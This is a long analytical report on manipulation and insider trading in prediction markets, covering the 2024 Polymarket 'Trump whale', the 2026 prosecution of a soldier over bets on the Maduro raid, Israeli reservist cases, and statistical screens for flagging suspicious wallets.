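The closest thing to such a test was unplanned. On October 18, 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Polymarket accounts had together bet $30 million on Donald Trump, according to Sherwood News. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that Trump's chances on prediction markets were then 5 to 10 points higher than in the leading poll-based forecasts. This raised the suspicion that someone was paying to make Trump look like the favourite. The economist Rajiv Sethi told the Journal that manipulation was the likely explanation. He had some reason to think so, because his earlier paper with Rothschild, *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), had examined the risk of manipulation by rich partisans in the 2012 presidential market.

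Polymarket investigated and announced on October 24 that all four accounts belonged to a French national with a background in finance, who had by then spent more than $45 million (Bloomberg, *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the company said it had found no evidence of manipulation and that he was "taking a directional position based on personal views of the election". Fortune also reported that the trader, who called himself Théo, told the Journal he only wanted to make money and had "absolutely no political agenda". Sethi withdrew his suggestion two weeks after making it, once he knew who the trader was and why he had bet.

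After the election, the analysis firm Chainalysis linked nine accounts to Théo, more than Polymarket had named, and put his winnings at about $79 million, according to CryptoSlate's *French trader netted $79 million from Donald Trump wagers on Polymarket*. The evidence against manipulation is mostly Théo's own word and an inquiry by Polymarket, which had an interest in the answer. It is still stronger than the evidence for manipulation, which was the size of the bets.

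A large bet is weak evidence of intent to manipulate because an honest believer would place one too. Someone who thinks Trump has a 60% chance and can buy shares at 50 cents should buy a lot of them, which raises the price just as a manipulator's buying would. But the believer wants the price to stay low until the buying is finished, and so has reason to split orders, wait for sellers and hide behind several accounts. A manipulator wants people to see the price jump and will pay more than necessary to make that happen. Hurried purchases at bad prices, fresh buying whenever the price slipped back, or money from a campaign would all be better evidence of manipulation than a $45 million total or multiple accounts, which are consistent with either motive.

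Winning doesn't clear him either, since a manipulator who had bought the same shares would have collected the same money. The markets' good record in 2024 has a similar weakness as evidence. Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of the presidential race by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. Markets without tight betting limits scored 0.166 to 0.185, and the poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252. But this was one race and Trump won it, so any forecast that gave him a higher probability scored better, even if manipulation had raised that probability.

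Their records from Kalshi are more helpful. Traders who had each made more than 5,000 trades there put 64% of their money in the main contract on Trump. They were risking their own money, on a separate exchange, on much the same view as Théo's. Some of them may have been copying Polymarket's price, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it makes it harder to believe that one man was propping up a false price.

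For someone watching the news, Théo's motive matters less than his influence on the price. Viewers saw a figure that looked like a crowd's judgement, but one person's opinion had helped to set it. The presidential market attracted nearly $3.7 billion in trading, yet it was not always deep. The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* reported that another bettor suffered "huge slippage", which means paying well above the displayed price because too few shares were on offer.

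One remedy is to limit the size of bets, as *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* recommends for elections. Such a limit would restrain rich manipulators, but also the rich traders who would bet against them. The record of PredictIt, a small American exchange with a cap of $850 per contract, suggests that these limits have drawbacks. PredictIt did worse than the uncapped markets in the 2024 race, with a score of 0.219. Its traders also tended to bet along party lines in 2016, when registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%.

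### The case that manipulators improve prices

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, argues that manipulators give other traders a financial reason to find out the truth. In the worked example, the manipulator who held the senator's price at 50 cents lost an average of $10,000 to the people who sold. The chance to make that much is a good reason to commission a poll.

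Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model this argument mathematically. Their manipulator has a target price and incurs a penalty that grows as the square of the gap between the target and the actual price. The other traders don't know the target, but they know roughly what to expect. If they expect a ten-point push upwards, they mark the price down by ten, so the average push has no effect. The unpredictable part of the push remains, and the more it varies, the more an informed trader can earn by betting against it. More traders therefore pay to become informed, and the price can end up more accurate on average than it would have been without a manipulator.

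The argument depends on traders being able to learn something useful through honest research. Such research can improve a forecast of the senator's race, but it will reveal little about a secret military raid, so the manipulator's losses there would go mainly to insiders. The argument also depends on traders having enough money to take the other side. *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) describes a laboratory experiment in which manipulators had ample funds and a single aim. They destroyed the market's ability to gather information and misled the people who were forecasting from its prices. And if traders mistake the push for news, as they seem to have done on Manifold, they won't bet against it.

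Even where the argument holds, it concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't help a viewer who saw the senator at 50% on the one evening when that number was false. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that newsrooms help such viewers by printing the exchange, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume beside any price, and by saying whether unusually one-sided trading had just moved it. Deck and colleagues found that manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while the standing offers to buy and sell stayed informative, so a reporter who looks at the order book may be harder to fool than one who copies the last price.

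The suspicion of manipulation can also do damage. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers used a market price to guide their decisions. Those who suspected manipulation trusted the price less and chose worse policies, even when nobody had tampered with it.

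## The first prosecutions: the Maduro raid and Google's internal data

In April 2026, US authorities brought their first charges over insider trading on prediction markets. They accused a soldier of betting on the secret raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which he had allegedly helped to plan. In May, they charged a Google employee over bets on the company's search data.

### Thirteen trades before a raid

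Gannon Ken Van Dyke joined the Army in 2008 and became a master sergeant, the second-highest enlisted rank, in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He served in the Special Forces and was stationed at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him on April 23, and the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* summarizes it. He has pleaded not guilty.

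Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke worked on the operation from about December 8, 2025, with access to classified information. According to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), he had signed agreements never to reveal such information, the latest on that same day. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account under the name Burdensome-Mix on December 26 and began trading the next day.

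He made 13 trades, all purchases of "yes" shares, on four questions: whether, by January 31, US forces would be in Venezuela, the US would invade, Maduro would be out of power, or President Trump would invoke war powers against the country. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on January 3, and Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), citing the indictment, puts his stake at $33,934 and his last trade on January 2. The Justice Department's summary gives $33,034 and January 26. The later date is probably an error, since he was allegedly trying to delete the account by January 6.

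These sums imply a very low price. If all his shares won, he held about 443,815 of them (the stake plus the profit, at $1 a share). The average price was then

$33,934 / 443,815 ≈ $0.076,

or 7.6 cents. The smaller stake gives 7.5 cents. Some of the shares may have lost, because the Justice Department names only two of the four questions, on Maduro's removal and on US forces, among those that paid out. The CFTC's own complaint allows a rough check. It concerns more than 436,000 shares in the contract on Maduro's removal and a profit of more than $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*. If that contract produced all of the $404,000, the shares cost about $32,000, or 7.3 cents each, and well over 90% of his money went into a single question.

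A buyer at 7.6 cents a share could expect a profit without being certain of the outcome. A planner who gave the raid only an even chance of removing Maduro by the end of January would have expected to make about $188,000 on these shares. But the low price doesn't prove inside knowledge, because someone who had merely followed the news and put the chance at 20% would still have expected to make about $55,000.

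According to the indictment, Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault, then moved them to a new brokerage account. By January 6 the press and social media had noticed the unusual trading. Prosecutors allege that he asked Polymarket that day to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. They say he also changed the email address on his cryptocurrency exchange account to one that wasn't in his name.

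If true, this suggests that he knew he had something to hide. It is weaker evidence of what he relied on when he bought, since any soldier who had won $400,000 betting on his own mission could expect trouble once people noticed. The replacement email address is more damaging because he allegedly created it on December 14, after joining the planning and before making any of the trades.

### The charges

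The criminal case has five charges. Three fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and depend on whether Van Dyke's contracts were swaps, a class of derivative that the Act defines.

| Charge | Requires a swap | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Using confidential government information for personal gain | Yes | 10 years |
| Theft of nonpublic government information | Yes | 10 years |
| Commodities fraud | Yes | 10 years |
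| Wire fraud | No | 20 years |
| Unlawful monetary transaction (moving the proceeds of a crime) | No | 10 years |

The CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day, seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and financial penalties, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges U.S. Service Member With Insider Trading* (2026). Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that it was the agency's first insider trading case over event contracts. A civil case can't lead to a prison sentence, but the CFTC only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove theirs beyond reasonable doubt.

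### How trading on a secret becomes a crime

The authorities rely on misappropriation, a theory that treats the source of the secret as the victim, because Van Dyke owed no duty to the strangers who sold him "yes" shares. An executive who trades her own company's shares on secret news cheats shareholders to whom she owes a duty, but an event contract has no shareholders. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for share trading in 1997, in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who had traded on a takeover planned by a client of his firm.

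The CFTC applies the theory through Rule 180.1, its general ban on fraud and manipulation, which it adopted in 2011. The agency modelled the rule on the one that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses for shares, and stated at the time that it would cover insider trading, as an analysis on Mondaq recounts. To win under this theory, the government has to establish several things:

- The information was material and nonpublic when the trader used it.
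- The trader owed a duty of trust or confidence to whoever supplied it.
- The trader broke that duty by secretly using the information for personal gain.
- The trader acted intentionally or recklessly, and not through an innocent mistake.
- The trade involved a product that the Commodity Exchange Act covers.

A trader commits the breach by using the secret, even if he tells no one. This defeats the argument Van Dyke's lawyer, Mark Geragos, wanted to make, that his client had kept his nondisclosure agreements because he never disclosed anything. Judge Margaret Garnett, who is hearing the case in Manhattan, ruled that the defence can't present compliance with those agreements as a defence to insider trading. She left some room in case Van Dyke takes the stand, telling Geragos that "if he testifies all bets are off," according to Inquisitr.

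The law of misappropriation has a gap that matters more for event contracts than for shares. A source that trades on its own secret, such as an airline that buys fuel derivatives, has deceived nobody. If a mayor buys contracts on her own resignation, it is therefore unclear whose secret she has misappropriated, although an exchange's rules may forbid the trade and the CFTC might call it manipulation.

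Government information has extra protection. A provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms bars federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade swaps for personal gain. It also bars anyone from stealing government information and trading on it. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after the actor's role in *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which characters try to profit from a stolen government report on the orange crop. The CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, said in a statement quoted by the law firm Lowenstein that the agency had never used the rule before the Van Dyke case. The rule suits the facts because prosecutors don't have to identify whom the soldier deceived. They need to show that he got the information through his job, that it wasn't public and that he traded on it.

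Federal prosecutors describe all this as routine. One of them, Nicholas Chiuchiolo, wrote that when someone turns "embezzled information" into money through a market, "the crime is popularly known as insider trading," according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). He is right about the conduct, which closely resembles O'Hagan's, but the market is new, and the defence has concentrated on that.

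### Swaps or bets

Federal law defines a swap to include a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In July, Van Dyke's lawyers argued in the civil case that the Maduro contracts fall outside this definition. They called the trades bets on geopolitics and denied that the CFTC had authority over them (Breen, in *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*). They also moved to dismiss the criminal charges.

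At a hearing on October 7, the defence lawyer Daniela Manzi told Judge Garnett that "this is gambling, not hedging" and that a swap needs a direct connection to an economic outcome. Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information and that "the swap is just part of it." Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, thought Garnett seemed sceptical of the defence throughout.

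Prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and argue that they were swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Tupikova's *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026). That court's judges had appeared to doubt during oral argument that Kalshi's sports contracts were swaps, according to Morvillo Abramowitz Grand Iason & Anello's *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (2026).

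The prosecutors seem to have the better argument on the wording of the definition. It requires only a "potential" consequence, and it covers the event whatever the buyer's motive. The fall of a government in an oil-producing country affects oil companies and lenders, and a firm with assets there could sensibly have bought the same "yes" shares as insurance. The defence can reply that if "associated with" means any link at all, the definition excludes hardly anything. A football match affects hotel bookings, so a bet on it between two friends might become a swap. Courts may well need to narrow the definition to prevent that, but they could exclude football and still include the removal of Maduro.

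The outcome also matters to the CFTC and Kalshi, because the CFTC's claim to regulate these markets and Kalshi's defence against state gambling regulators depend on the same definition. The CFTC got permission to file its own argument against dismissing the criminal charges, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*. A ruling that the Maduro contract was just a bet would have helped both Van Dyke and the state regulators.

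Garnett denied the motion to dismiss but left the swap question for trial, according to Inquisitr. The jury will therefore have to decide whether the trades were swaps or gambling. That is an unusual question for jurors, and their answer won't bind any other court. Van Dyke can appeal a conviction, and an appeals court's ruling would carry far more weight than the verdict. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, which would leave the legal question open.

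### Whether a military secret is property

The swap argument doesn't affect the wire fraud charge, which carries the longest sentence. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The defence answers this charge by arguing that military secrets aren't "property."

Business secrets can be property under fraud law. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a Wall Street Journal columnist who had tipped off stockbrokers about his upcoming columns. The court held that the Journal's unpublished articles were its property and that it had a right to decide how to use them before publication. That reasoning may not extend to military plans, because a newspaper makes money from its information and an army doesn't sell its plans for raids.

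A more recent decision helps Van Dyke. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers New York, whose rulings Garnett has to follow, overturned fraud convictions over a hedge fund's trading on leaked plans for Medicare payment rates. The court held that the government's interest in keeping the plans confidential was regulatory and that the plans were not government property.

A raid plan differs from a payment rate in ways that could matter. The plan cost money to prepare and would have lost most of its value if anyone else had learned of it, much like the newspaper's column. But all government secrets cost something to produce, and if that were enough to make them property, the 2022 decision would mean very little. The argument that the plan was not property looks like the defence's best on appeal. If it succeeded, it would also threaten the charge of moving criminal proceeds, which requires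 an underlying crime. To clear him of everything on the law alone, his lawyers would probably have to win both the swaps and property arguments.

They also argued that the wire fraud charge has no victim. "Who does he pay restitution to?" asked Zach Intrater, another of Van Dyke's lawyers, who told the judge, "You can never figure that out." The blockchain does show which wallets sold the shares, so an analyst could at least list the accounts that lost. It is harder to say how much Van Dyke cost them, because some would have sold to another buyer at about the same price. Under the misappropriation theory, however, the victim is the government.

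### Proving what he knew

Even if the prosecutors win every legal argument, they must still show that Van Dyke had secret information when he traded and that he used it. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," Geragos said at a hearing on December 1, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. His lawyers have not explicitly conceded that he made the trades.

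The argument that everything was public has some support, because people outside the military were buying the same contract. But if the public knew a raid was coming, the shares should have cost more than 7 or 8 cents. The timing also looks bad for him. He allegedly opened the account less than three weeks after joining the planning, then put nearly all the money into one question.

But prosecutors may have to reveal how the military plans such operations in order to show exactly what he knew on December 27. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets them ask the judge to approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, or to let them withhold details that the defence doesn't need. The government announced in May that it would make such a request, according to the court reporting site Inner City Press (2026). Geragos argued in June that the Act didn't apply and complained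 that the military was revoking his client's security clearance. Garnett did not appear to take the argument seriously.

The restrictions make it harder for the defence to argue that the information was already public. Its lawyers need to compare what Van Dyke knew with what newspapers had printed, and a summary may leave out the details they need. But prosecutors can avoid the most sensitive material. The operation is over and the president has announced it, so they may need little more than witnesses who can say when Van Dyke joined the planning and roughly what he learned.

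Members of Van Dyke's unit are expected to give that evidence, probably in disguise and under false names. The defence objected that Van Dyke could look unreliable if he testified and used their real names.

The lawyers may also argue that he didn't know he was doing anything wrong. In November they asked prosecutors for any information showing what the military had told him about permitted and forbidden "financial activity". They planned to argue that such trading by military personnel wasn't widely seen as illegal or improper. Prosecutors replied that other people's bets are irrelevant unless Van Dyke knew about them at the time and drew conclusions from them. That seems right. A vague military policy on gambling could help to explain a bet on the Super Bowl, but it does much less to explain why someone would bet on a classified operation he had promised to keep secret.

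On December 1 the defence also disputed whether the case belonged in New York (ABC News, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026)). Van Dyke lived in North Carolina, while Polymarket is based in Manhattan. The trial went ahead in New York as planned, with jury selection on December 7. Opening statements were due the next day (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* (2026)), and Reuters expected the trial to last less than two weeks.

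Former prosecutors broadly agreed that the allegations should make for a strong case, according to an article carried by the law firm McKool Smith. The article added that the government would have to show that the contracts were swaps. Intrater seems to largely agree. He told Garnett at an early hearing that he doubted there would be many disputes about "the actual event" and expected his legal motions to decide the case, PBS reported. Those motions have not ended the case, so the defence now needs the jury to doubt either the facts or the government's description of the contracts.

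### Google's search rankings

The misappropriation theory applies to company employees as readily as to soldiers, as the law firm Debevoise pointed out in *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026). A month after Van Dyke's arrest, the authorities used the theory against a Google employee, Spagnuolo, who had allegedly made about $1.2 million on Polymarket.

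Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the people and subjects that attracted the most interest on its search engine. Polymarket has offered contracts on who will appear in it. According to the CFTC's complaint, as Mondaq describes it, Spagnuolo learned the rankings through his job and traded on them before they were public, allegedly breaching a duty of trust and confidence to Google.

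A completed ranking is safer to trade on than an unfinished military operation. Even with the information he allegedly had, Van Dyke still risked losing money because of bad weather, a cancelled mission or a failed raid. An employee who has seen the final list faces almost no risk beyond a late change or a dispute over the contract's wording.

The legal difficulties are almost the reverse of those in the soldier's case. The Supreme Court's 1987 decision on business secrets readily covers a company's unpublished data, so the argument about property is much weaker here. The case also needs no disguised witnesses or summaries of classified plans. But it is harder to show that the contract was a swap. Maduro's removal plainly affected the oil business, while the economic consequence of one singer ranking above another in a list of searches is harder to explain. The government could point to advertising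 and record sales, but a court that wanted to limit the definition of a swap would be more tempted to start with this case than with the soldier's.

The Eddie Murphy rule covers only government information, so it doesn't apply to Google's data. The CFTC's civil case over that data therefore has to rely on Rule 180.1 alone, while the Van Dyke complaint relies on several provisions.

### Discipline without a prosecution

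Employers and exchanges can act without settling any of these questions, because they need only show a breach of their own rules. Kalshi disciplined a video editor who worked for the YouTube creator MrBeast and had traded on contracts about his employer's videos. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, in breach of its policy.

This makes private discipline faster than a prosecution and easier to apply to small sums, since a federal case over a few thousand dollars would rarely be worth bringing. But the public learns only what the company decides to release, and no judge tests its account. Dismissing an employee also doesn't compensate the people who lost money on the other side of the trades.

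Company policies also matter in court. An employee who has signed a clear ban on betting with confidential information can hardly claim to have misunderstood the duty. Van Dyke's lawyers, by contrast, hope to benefit from unclear military rules. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises traders to check whether their insider trading policies cover prediction markets. A policy written for share trading may not cover a bet on a product's launch date or on whether a chief executive uses a certain word in a speech.

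### How the platforms look for insiders

Polymarket says it flagged Van Dyke's trading to the authorities and cooperated with the investigation. According to ABC News, it has increased its monitoring of suspicious trades since his arrest. Its rules now forbid trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bar people who can influence an outcome from trading on it. Garnett said at the October hearing that Polymarket's users must agree not to trade on inside information. The company has referred dozens of traders to the Justice Department.

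Accounts that deserve a closer look are fairly easy to find. Burdensome-Mix was new, bet almost entirely on one subject, bought at long odds just before a surprise event and withdrew most of the money within hours. Members of the public noticed its unusual trading within days. Researchers have since applied similar tests to thousands of wallets that bet on military action.

Identifying the person behind the account is harder. Traders usually have to convert dollars into cryptocurrency and back, often through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Prosecutors in the Van Dyke case listed cryptocurrency exchange records, search warrants, social media accounts and grand jury subpoenas among their evidence, according to PBS. A prediction market can flag a wallet by itself, but it usually needs the government's help to get another company's records.

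Surveillance of this kind is best at catching careless people. An insider who used an old account, made some losing bets on other subjects and waited a few months before moving the money would look much more like an ordinary trader. Splitting the stake among several wallets would also make detection harder. The known cases may therefore not be representative of how insiders usually trade.

The referrals are also hard to interpret, because a referral is only a suspicion, and some of the traders may have been lucky or good at reading the news. It is impossible to tell whether dozens of referrals reflect thorough policing or a small part of the problem without knowing how many accounts Polymarket examined, how large the trades were and how many referrals led to charges. Polymarket earns goodwill with regulators by referring traders, but each public case also reminds ordinary traders that the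 person selling to them may already know the outcome.

Kalshi knows its customers' names, so it can check them against lists of people who shouldn't trade a particular contract, such as a company's staff, and block them in advance. This requires someone to supply the list, and an insider can still ask a friend to place the bet. Polymarket's international exchange mostly sees the pattern after the purchase. By the time anyone asked about the Burdensome-Mix account, most of the money had already left it.

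## Bets placed before military strikes

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran. In the hours before, six new Polymarket wallets bought "yes" shares in the contract "US strikes Iran by February 28?", some for as little as 10 cents, and together made about $1.2 million. A trader using the name Magamyman first bought 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by the law professors Mitts and Ofir (2026), reports these figures.

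Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, places the same trades before a strike in October 2024, citing Mitts and Ofir. The October date is a mistake, because Mitts and Ofir give the date as February 28, 2026, which is also the deadline in the contract's name.

The six wallets were among a much larger group of winners. Quartz reports that the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps flagged the six, and that people traded more than $529 million in Polymarket contracts on the timing of US strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Racket News' *Warriors' Casino* recounts that the New York Times found at least 16 accounts that made more than $100,000 after betting on the eve of the attack, and more than 100 that cashed out over $10,000. With so many winners, an analyst can find a few whose timing looks extraordinary, but it is hard to tell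 whether they had inside information or got lucky.

### The Israeli prosecutions

Israeli prosecutors say they know who placed some earlier bets on Iran. On February 12, 2026, the authorities announced charges against a military reservist and a civilian for what they called "serious security offenses", according to AP. The charges include bribery and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors did not at first identify the trades (Michigan Public, 2026), but a Tel Aviv court later released details of the indictment.

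The reservist, an air force officer, allegedly agreed to give the civilian secret information about the timing of Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025 and to split the betting profits equally. Christians for Israel's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* reports that before the opening attack on June 13, the officer attended a secret briefing at an air base, told the civilian to expect the strike overnight and recommended a larger bet. Three bets made $128,432, $17,704 and $6,195, a total of about $152,000. The civilian allegedly shared the messages with five close friends on WhatsApp and warned them that spreading the secret could get everyone jailed. When press reports about such bets appeared in January, the two began deleting their messages.

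Prosecutors say in the indictment that the leak could have endangered aircrews. The Israeli military says the leak caused no operational harm, according to CTech's *Israelis indicted over Polymarket betting using classified military intel*. The defence denies any intent to harm state security, according to Hidabroot's *Civilian and Reservist Indicted for Using Classified Information to Bet*. The military and the prosecutors may both be right, since a leak can be dangerous even if no enemy notices it in time.

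Israeli prosecutors don't have to deal with whether an event contract is a swap, because bribery and security offences don't depend on it. That question is a problem for American prosecutors in the Van Dyke case.

Prosecutors charged another air force officer in May, and he said in his defence that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling." In August the authorities arrested an air force major over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen, on suspicion of breach of trust, a lesser offence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. That month The Wall Street Journal reported that US authorities were preparing charges against a service member suspected of making more than $1 million from bets on operations in Iran and Venezuela. A decision could come in the autumn, according to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian-language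 summary of the report.

### What analysts look for

Unlike prosecutors, who can read a suspect's messages, outside analysts have only the public record of trades. They look for wallets whose trades resemble those an insider might make, but each of the usual signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why an insider might show it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New wallet | The owner opened it to use one secret | War news attracts first-time bettors |
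| Low price paid | The insider knows the event is likelier than the price implies | Some people like small bets with large payouts |
| Purchase just before the event | Plans change, so the insider waits | Interest rises as a crisis develops |
| Bets on one subject | The secret is useless elsewhere | The owner follows one region closely |
| Perfect record, no early sales | The insider is sure of the payout | One lucky bet is also a perfect record |
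| Shared funding | One person runs several wallets | An exchange pays thousands of customers from the same wallet |

The signs also tend to occur together for innocent reasons, so an analyst can't treat them as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who hears on the radio that war may be close, opens an account that evening and puts $3,000 on a strike will have a new wallet, bets on only one subject and good timing.

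Someone who has seen the order for an attack can profit more from a contract that names the exact day, because traders who merely expect an attack would struggle to pick it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. "Yes" shares cost 43 cents on average when the contract covered more than a week, and 10 cents when it named a single day. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet made a profit of about $1,300 on the longer contracts and $9,000 on the one-day contracts.

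The collective, a nonprofit research group that campaigns against corruption, looked for several of these signs in bets on the US strike on Iran of June 21, 2025. It searched for longshot bets, which it defines as purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at 35 cents or less. It found one such bet on "yes" in the contracts with deadlines on the Thursday and Friday before the strike, and that bet lost. In the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday it found 19, worth $164,292, mostly placed in the hours before the bombers arrived. Eight wallets together made $1.8 million. Four of them had bought almost nothing but winning shares and sold almost none early.

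The comparison between dates is the most persuasive evidence of advance knowledge, because if people had been guessing when the strike would come, more of them should have guessed Thursday or Friday and lost. The US also used decoy bombers and stealth aircraft, so there was no visible build-up to reveal the hour. But public tension was rising all week, and the 19 bets all depended on the same strike, so their success is closer to one unlikely coincidence than to 19 separate ones.

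### Mitts and Ofir's $143 million

To look for a wider pattern, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market, because a person may know a secret about one event and nothing about the next. The score combines five measures:

- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
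- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profit
- how close to the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader backed one side

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what the two professors call anomalous profit. That win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what random shuffling produced.

Luck alone can't explain a gap that large for the group as a whole. But Mitts and Ofir used profit as one of the five measures for choosing the group, so it was bound to win more often than average. Unless they put the shuffled data through the same selection, this explains some of the gap.

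The $143 million averages about $680 for each of the 210,718 pairs, and the screen flagged more than four pairs for every wallet in the study. That looks more like a large number of active traders who are often right than thousands of people each trading on one military secret. Mitts seems to accept this. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he says he would count the county-by-county models that traders built for the 2024 election as nonpublic information, and he calls the method "just a statistical screen".

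The professors describe $143 million as almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen excludes sales and positions under $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. This is reasonable for informed trading, which includes trading based on lawful research, but the figure for insider trading alone could be much smaller than $143 million.

### The Orcas

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's April report is narrower and more informative about military contracts. It covered 66,425 longshot bets, of which 14% won. The figure was 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets, although no longshot costs more than 35 cents. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods.

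A 52% win rate at those prices means that the market badly underestimated the likelihood of military action. Insider trading would produce that result, and so would a public that was too slow to believe that war was coming. A few major surprise strikes could also account for much of it, because one strike settles many contracts at once and every "yes" bet on them wins.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) examined 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 wallets and sorted the wallets by behaviour. It classed 3,278 as whales, which trade heavily across many markets; 760 as bots, which seem at least partly automated; and 7,761 as small fish. The remaining 556 were "Orcas", the paper's term for the most likely insiders. An Orca bets in fewer than 100 markets and on no more than two topics, and wins at least three-quarters of its longshot bets.

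The collective found 152 Orcas active in military markets. According to Nieberg's *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations* (2026), these Orcas staked $2 million on military longshots, won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million, or roughly $52,500 each. More than half of all Orcas made their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account.

The 97.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because a wallet has to win most of its longshots to count as an Orca. Wallets selected this way would have an excellent record even if they had only been lucky. The new accounts and the narrow betting are better evidence, since luck doesn't make an account new, but both are also typical of ordinary newcomers.

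### How many wallets win by luck

Suppose that no bettor has inside information and that each of the 12,355 wallets made n longshot bets, each with an independent 14% chance of winning, the average in the April report. The expected number of wallets with perfect records is then 12,355 × 0.14ⁿ.

| Longshot bets per wallet | Chance of winning them all | Perfect wallets expected by luck |
|---|---|---|
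| 1 | 14% | 1,730 |
| 2 | 1.96% | 242 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 34 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 5 |

Whether luck could explain the 556 Orcas depends almost entirely on how many wallets bet only once or twice. If a third of the wallets made a single longshot bet, luck alone would produce about 577 perfect records, slightly more than the number of Orcas, assuming one winning bet is enough to qualify as an Orca. But a wallet that wins four longshots on unrelated events is very hard to explain by luck, even among 12,000 wallets.

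For several winning bets to be much stronger evidence of inside information than one, the events have to be unrelated, and in military markets they often aren't. Four bets on the same strike give an analyst hardly more evidence than one. If 150 strangers each buy "yes" at a fair price of 20 cents before a possible strike, there is an 80% chance that all of them lose and a 20% chance that all 150 end up with perfect records.

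The collective's April report compares wallets that bet on longshots in two kinds of market. In markets on elections and approval ratings, 11% of these wallets won at least 90% of their longshot bets. Few people can have inside knowledge of how millions will vote, so this figure may serve as a baseline. In markets whose outcomes a government, an army or a central bank decides, the figure was 18%. If the baseline is fair, inside information isn't needed to explain about 11 in every 18 of the near-perfect records in the second group. The other seven are unexplained, and some of those may belong to good analysts.

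The same reasoning applies to any single flagged wallet. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet at long odds and 50 belong to insiders. A test that catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 239 wallets, of which about one in six will belong to an insider. If the test wrongly flags only 0.2% of the rest, about two in three flagged wallets will belong to an insider. These error rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Measuring them would require a long list of wallets whose owners are already known to have had, or not had, inside information, and only a few prosecutions can supply such cases.

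The known cases suggest that some accounts are misclassified. Gillison reports for Reuters that Van Dyke's account is not among the 152 military Orcas because he built up his position too slowly. A filter by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, which flags new accounts that trade on one event and then go quiet, did better on the raid he allegedly bet on. According to Nechepurenko, one flagged account's profit matched the figure in his indictment to the dollar. But the filter flagged 1,950 accounts, and one match is weak evidence about the others.

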